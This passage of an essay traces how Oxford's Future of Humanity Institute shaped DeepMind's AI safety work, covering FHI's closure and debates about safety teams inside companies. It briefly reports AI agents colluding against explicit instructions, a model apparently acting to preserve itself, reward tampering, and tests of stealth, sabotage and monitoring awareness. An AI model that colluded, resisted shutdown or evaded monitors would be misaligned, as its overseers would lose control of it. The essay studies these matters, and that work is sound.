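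In 2024, DeepMind adopted a policy along these lines, the Frontier Safety Framework, which ties levels of dangerous capability to the measures the company should take when a model reaches them. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the later versions in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. (Rohin Shah leads DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team.) Version 2 was much clearer about which security and deployment measures each level calls for, and it was the first such framework from any company to include a section on misalignment. Version 3 added harmful manipulation, one of the risks that Shevlane and his co-authors had used as an example. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

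DeepMind used the framework, for example, in a report on its model Gemini 3 Pro. To judge whether the model could work against its developers, DeepMind tested its ability to act stealthily and to understand its own situation, such as whether it was being monitored. As in the 2023 paper, these tests measured what the model could do. DeepMind has since also built tests of what a model is inclined to do, including "honeypots" that recreate real deployment situations in which a model has a chance to sabotage something.

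The framework has the same logic as the paper, and Dafoe worked on both, so a connection is likely. But the paper was not necessarily the framework's only source, or even its main one, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published comparable policies in 2023 and DeepMind was under pressure to have one too.

Shah thinks people in AI safety put too much weight on testing before release. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, Shah believes these tests bring too little benefit for the considerable resources they take. Shah expects capabilities to rise smoothly enough that a developer can roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. He thinks a model's inclination to misbehave is harder to predict, because a small change late in training can alter it. DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as helping someone write a suicide note, before every launch.

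### The freeze and the closure

Most of the moves to DeepMind had little to do with FHI's troubles. Leike, Abel, McGrath, Kenton and Farquhar had all left or finished their work with FHI by 2020, and Sastry and Saunders had been interns there in 2017. The institute was growing in those years. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, and its staff peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic.

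In its closing statement, FHI dates its decline from 2020, when the faculty "imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring". In his history, Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of lead researchers, especially the younger ones. Because FHI could not hire, it never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level. FHI says the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

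Sandberg illustrates the administrative burden with a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough gives a more serious case from 2020. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but part of it was for outside software engineers, and accepting it through the university proved too difficult, so the extension never happened.

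All of this comes from FHI's side. Ord posted the closing statement on FHI's website, Sandberg spent 18 years at the institute, and much of Ough's account rests on interviews with former staff. Ough dates the start of the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, a detail missing from both of FHI's own accounts.

When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had already issued on the closure. According to that statement, the university regularly reviews how best to organise its research and decided to close FHI after such a review. It acknowledged the institute's contribution to a new field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The statement doesn't mention a freeze. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Nick Bostrom says the university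 told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the decision had nothing to do with a racist email he wrote in 1996. The university had suspended him over the email for part of 2023, then reinstated him.

The best evidence for the university's side comes from FHI's own people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that being uncooperative had constantly done FHI serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his August 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Some of the quarrels were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of university email and travelled without filling in risk assessments, and the faculty once paid the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel.

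FHI was also a poor fit for the faculty that housed it. It had grown larger than the faculty, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. But the Global Priorities Institute, another young group with large questions and ties to the same donors, was still open in the same faculty when FHI closed. Ough attributes this to its more conventional academic work. The faculty could seemingly accept such an institute if it was willing to work like a university department, which FHI was not.

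### Pay and computing power

AI companies could offer researchers things that Oxford could not. FHI's donors were generous, but it still had to pay new staff on the university's pay scales. It is hard to say how much pay mattered to the people who left, who have mostly given other reasons in public, such as Leike's wish to run experiments.

Computing power was probably a weaker draw in 2017 than it is now. Any university could have paid for the computing behind the Atari experiments with human feedback, so few people can have left FHI then because they lacked hardware. Training a leading language model now costs far more than a philosophy faculty can afford, and a good deal of safety work also needs access to a model's weights and the systems that run it. Evans's group has shown that outsiders can still do a lot with smaller or publicly available models, but they can't change how Gemini is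 trained.

### Inside the companies or outside

At the end of the same interview, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Shah gave a reason to join a company's safety team. He said such teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work people actually do to make AI systems safe.

Shah's argument depends on how a model like Gemini is built. The company has to produce a single set of weights that follows instructions, handles many languages, runs fast, stays safe and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, and somebody has to show that each one won't break anything else. Shah said his team had plenty of ideas and was mainly short of people to put the obvious ones into practice.

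A recent example is the use of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. Shah and Farquhar report that their team helped to build probes into Gemini's defences, which was complicated because it involved so many parts of the company's infrastructure. An academic could have invented the probes but would not have been able to install them in Gemini. Good ideas also come from outside the company. When Wiblin asked which external research had been most useful to DeepMind, Shah named work by the non-profit Redwood Research on how to use a model safely when its developers don't trust it.

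On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams aren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because their work can conflict with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He named Hassabis among the company heads who often speak of the danger but have done too little about it. He rejected the argument that a company must build the technology first because it alone would use it well, and he doubted that governments would regulate in time.

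Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that company staff can use. But he had spent years telling himself the risks were remote so that he could continue work he loved, and he suspected others were doing the same.

Neither Shah nor Bengio is a neutral adviser, because Shah runs a team that recruits and Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that hopes to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and Bengio said in the letter that it lacked time and people.

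They also start from different estimates of the danger. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a career spent preventing it, but he knows of no argument that makes him expect it by default. In December 2025 he thought AI systems that could match human AI researchers might be a decade away. That would leave time to find problems in each model and fix them in the next. Bengio thinks no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, and he was writing after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents had colluded against explicit instructions. By July 2026 Shah's own team was working directly on current Gemini models, partly as a hedge in case these or their near successors end up driving AI research.

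Some people who have worked on company safety teams agree with Bengio. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He left for METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that it had put new products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently thought the problem was with OpenAI and not with working at any AI company.

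Shah argues persuasively for the narrower point that if a company is going to release a model anyway, people on the inside are best placed to add the monitors and fix the training. Bengio's complaint is about how soon the company builds its next model, and a safety team can do its job well without affecting that. It may even speed up the next model by removing a reason for delay. Shah comes closer to Bengio's concern in his answer to a different question. He expects AI to accelerate technical safety research about as much as it accelerates AI development, but fears that governance will fall behind. He said that if he had to change careers, speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices.

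## How much FHI shaped DeepMind's safety work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how DeepMind plans to build AGI without severe harm to humanity. At least three of the paper's 30 authors had worked at FHI: Allan Dafoe, Sebastian Farquhar and Zac Kenton. This doesn't show that the plan's ideas came from FHI, since people pick up new ideas when they change jobs.

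In FHI's own history, Sandberg writes that on many topics FHI "was not the only early actor", and that others in its network often did most of the work of building a field. In his account, one of FHI's main roles was to be a stable place where researchers in new fields could visit, meet and talk.

### Seven joint papers

The table sorts the main papers that link FHI and DeepMind by how close the tie was:

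| Tie | Papers |
|---|---|
| One author worked at FHI and another at DeepMind | *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), *Agent Incentives* (2021), *Path-Specific Objectives* (2022), *Human Control* (2023) |
| A DeepMind author also had a title at FHI, or was moving between the two | *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) |
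| A DeepMind author had worked at FHI earlier | *Discovering Agents* (2022), *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), *MONA* (2025), *General agents contain world models* (2025), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) |

Only seven papers in eight years are joint work in the full sense, and one of them, *Agent Incentives*, replaced another. On FHI's side, Ryan Carey co-wrote four of the seven, Stuart Armstrong two, and Dafoe one. At least two of Carey's papers list his affiliation as the University of Oxford instead of FHI, so a strict count would be lower. If Armstrong and Carey had worked elsewhere, the two institutions might never have published a technical result together.

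The papers by former FHI staff are the most recent and include the most influential on company policy, but they are the weakest evidence that FHI shaped DeepMind's safety work. For example, by the time Kenton wrote *Discovering Agents*, he had spent longer in machine learning elsewhere than at FHI.

### Marcus Hutter's circle

"AI Safety Gridworlds" lists DeepMind as the affiliation of all eight authors. The only other institution it lists is the Australian National University, where Tom Everitt was doing a doctorate under Marcus Hutter. Jan Leike and Shane Legg had also been Hutter's doctoral students. Laurent Orseau was not his student but had written papers with him. So half of the team came from the small group of theorists who study AIXI. Every technical paper that FHI and DeepMind wrote together also had at least one of these four as an author.

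This suggests a rival explanation, in which DeepMind's safety ideas came mainly from the theory of ideal agents, and FHI was a place where the theorists met. The dates fit it well. In 2007, three years before Legg helped to found DeepMind, he and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. On this definition, an agent is intelligent if it collects a lot of reward across many environments, with simple ones counting for more. The measure depends on how much reward the agent gets, not on what the reward is for. The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom published five years later, is close to a consequence of this formula. Everitt and colleagues warn that if two agents of very different intelligence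 have conflicting goals in the same environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

Theorists in this school also identified several safety problems without a co-author at FHI. In 2011 Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can rewrite their own code and agents that can alter their own observations. An agent that controls what it observes can show itself a high reward whatever is really happening, which is the worry behind later work on reward tampering. That same year, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. He was involved in DeepMind's safety work for far longer than anyone from FHI, and co-authored the gridworlds paper, the preferences paper, the reward modeling programme, at least two of the joint papers with FHI and the 2025 plan. He also signed the plan's public announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

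There is some direct evidence that FHI was a meeting place. Sandberg includes a 2016 photograph of Everitt, Leike and Armstrong working together on technical AI safety. In 2018 Armstrong wrote two papers with Xavier O'Rourke of ANU, one on making agents indifferent to certain events and one on safe uses of an AI that only answers questions. That December, a reviewer compared the main safety groups' output for the year to help donors choose between them. Among the papers the reviewer discussed, ANU researchers had co-written papers with both FHI and DeepMind, but so had OpenAI researchers.

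Before 2016, no one in Hutter's circle seems to have asked how to interrupt a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruption. That question grew out of Armstrong's work on indifference, which began in 2010, and the corrigibility paper he wrote with researchers at MIRI. A reasonable guess is that Armstrong brought the problem to *Safely Interruptible Agents* and Orseau brought much of the theory for solving it.

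### Whose problems they were

In their 2018 review of the field, Everitt and colleagues compared the safety problems that different groups were working on. They had to infer the lists for FHI and ANU from recent papers. For DeepMind they used the gridworlds, and for OpenAI they used *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities had published in June 2016. "Related" in the table means a similar problem under another name:

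| DeepMind's problem | FHI | *Concrete Problems* | ANU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | Yes | No | Related |
| Negative side effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe exploration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward gaming | Related | Related | Related |
| Distributional shift | No | Yes | No |
| Self-modification | No | No | Yes |
| Absent supervisor | No | No | No |
| Adversaries | No | No | No |

Interruptibility is the only problem FHI and DeepMind shared that *Concrete Problems* does not cover. That paper, from DeepMind's sister company, covers side effects and safe exploration, so DeepMind could have found both there without talking to FHI.

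The fact that both groups worked on a problem doesn't show which one got it from the other, and the table omits smaller contributions, such as Toby Ord's tomato garden. But the table gives little reason to conclude that FHI set DeepMind's agenda.

### What became of interruption

Later in 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind grouped safety problems under three headings. They kept *specification* and *robustness* from the gridworlds and added *assurance*, which covers monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that writes for policymakers, has divided the field in the same way.

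"AI Safety Gridworlds" treated interruptibility as a specification problem, which a designer could solve by choosing the right learning algorithm. A year later it was reclassified as an example of assurance, a way for operators to enforce limits on a running system.

By 2025 DeepMind was approaching the problem through both training and security measures. Shah and colleagues suggest training models to tell users what they are doing, to check with them before any important and irreversible action, and to pause or act cautiously after unexpectedly negative feedback. Such a model would cooperate with its operators, whereas the agent in the 2016 theorem was merely indifferent to them. In case the training fails, they would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who might be stealing. They would limit what it can access, log what it does and have other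 systems watch it, none of which requires a proof about what the model has learned.

The team's July 2026 summary has no section on interruption. The closest work it describes is an investigation of cases where a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself. Ten years earlier, Orseau and Armstrong had shown theoretically why an agent might learn to avoid interruption. DeepMind could now look for something similar in a real model, and Shah and Farquhar report that researchers traced the behaviour in these cases to a more mundane cause, ambiguous instructions.

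### What became of reward learning

The other main technical problem FHI studied was that an agent can steer the feedback it learns from. In their 2018 reward modeling programme, Leike and colleagues were fairly hopeful about learning what users want. They reasoned that an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either, so a model might learn people's intentions in the same way.

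By 2025 the main worry was that people could not judge the work of a system more capable than themselves. Shah and colleagues compare this to judging a move by AlphaGo. They want *amplified oversight*, meaning feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. An agent that fools its judge is still influencing its own reward, so Armstrong's problem remains.

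Armstrong's solutions do not appear in the 2025 plan. It cites two works with him as first author, one about the poor record of AI predictions and one about races between AI developers, but neither is about reward learning. It also cites none of the four papers on incentives that Carey wrote with DeepMind's researchers. Everitt co-wrote all four and helped to write the plan, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight, though citations are a crude measure of influence.

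The reason is probably the timetable. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want measures that a company can quickly add to its existing training methods. They accept that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They mention agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, only as a longer-term bet for someone to invest in. The decision to favor measures that could be ready sooner sidelined Hutter's theory as much as Armstrong's.

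The causal work has lasted better. "Causal Alignment" is still one of the team's areas in Shah and Farquhar's summary, and it continues the joint research more clearly than anything else the team does, though it is a small part of the team's current work. Its central question has changed. Everitt and Carey started from a diagram and asked what an agent would benefit from changing. The present group runs experiments on agents to find out what they believe, want and intend, and hopes to develop a general theory from the results.

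### FHI's more lasting influence

FHI's philosophy influenced the 2025 plan more than its mathematics did. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then fixing it. They argue that this approach is unsuitable for harms that could cripple or end humanity, because nobody can wait for one to happen before responding. As a precedent, they point to the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to work out in advance whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They cite Ord's book on existential risk for the clearest examples of severe harm. They also warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival goes ahead, citing the model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

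These are FHI's characteristic concerns, and a company might not have reached them on its own. But even here DeepMind took only part of what FHI offered. The plan covers systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defers the new risks of superintelligence, the subject of Bostrom's book, to future work. DeepMind justifies this by assuming that capabilities will rise without sudden large jumps, so researchers can test each generation of safety measures before they need the next.

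The team has since moved even further from FHI's way of working. For years it preferred conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence and avoided Gemini's day-to-day safety problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think progress on current models should carry over to the models that will speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough.

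### OpenAI, Berkeley and other sources

Most of the methods that DeepMind's safety team uses today came from neither FHI nor Hutter. Its work on amplified oversight focuses mainly on *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's arguments. Honesty is the winning strategy if lies are easier to refute than to defend.

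A dishonest debater can get around this by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't tell which part contains it. Under DeepMind's proposed remedy, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find the mistake. The dishonest debater then has to say which estimate is wrong, but can't because the argument is too complicated for either side to follow. Shah and Farquhar present this as progress, not a full solution.

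Redwood Research contributed much to the idea of keeping a model safe even if it is hostile. Another large part of the team's work is reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning is often an unreliable guide on easy questions, where the model doesn't need it, but it is useful to a monitor on hard problems, where the model can't reach the answer without writing down the steps. Nobody at FHI in 2016 could have proposed this, because no model then reasoned at length in words.

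Berkeley may have supplied DeepMind's safety teams with more influential people than Oxford did. Rohin Shah came from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Anca Dragan, also from Berkeley, led DeepMind's wider safety and alignment organisation by 2024. She had co-written the proposal for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which people at FHI and DeepMind discussed at a joint seminar in 2016, years before she took that role.

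Outside donors also mattered, though less visibly. They funded much of the Oxford side of the partnership, while DeepMind paid its own staff. Sandberg records $1.8 million for FHI researchers from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Two research centres, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, started in 2016, the year of the first joint paper, and connected FHI with AI engineers and policymakers.

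### Who lent credibility to whom

The partnership's defenders can argue that it made safety respectable among machine learning researchers. FHI had wanted this, and a paper with a DeepMind author at a good conference was a sensible way to pursue it. The reviewer who advised donors in 2018 also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical papers would persuade them. The reviewer considered DeepMind's pursuit of reward modeling more newsworthy than the ideas themselves, so a company's interest had some value even when it added little that was new.

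It is harder to show that the joint papers changed many minds. *Concrete Problems* appeared in the month the interruptibility paper was presented, came from better-known companies and covered more topics, and FHI as an institution did not contribute to it. The reviewer hoped that machine learning papers without gridworld results would one day look odd, but in the first year only one paper that cited the gridworlds used them. Alex Turner, who later co-wrote the 2025 plan, also used them in a blog post. Researchers had accepted some of FHI's problems as proper computer science but left out existential risk, the reason FHI cared about them. As late as May 2020, it was hard to find a technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at any length.

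A cynic would say that DeepMind got credibility and a wave of headlines about its "big red button" in exchange for part of one researcher's time. Nothing on public record suggests that FHI could inspect DeepMind's models or delay a release. The first version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, also contained no binding commitments, which the safety team defended by saying the science was young.

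DeepMind probably did not work with FHI mainly for the institute's reputation, because it made little use of it. Nearly all the public accounts of the seminars come from FHI. DeepMind also went on to spend far more on safety than publicity would require. Its AGI safety group grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, when it had between 30 and 50 people, about as many as FHI had employed at its peak. FHI probably gained more standing from the partnership than DeepMind did, since it was a small institute trying to persuade engineers to take its subject seriously.
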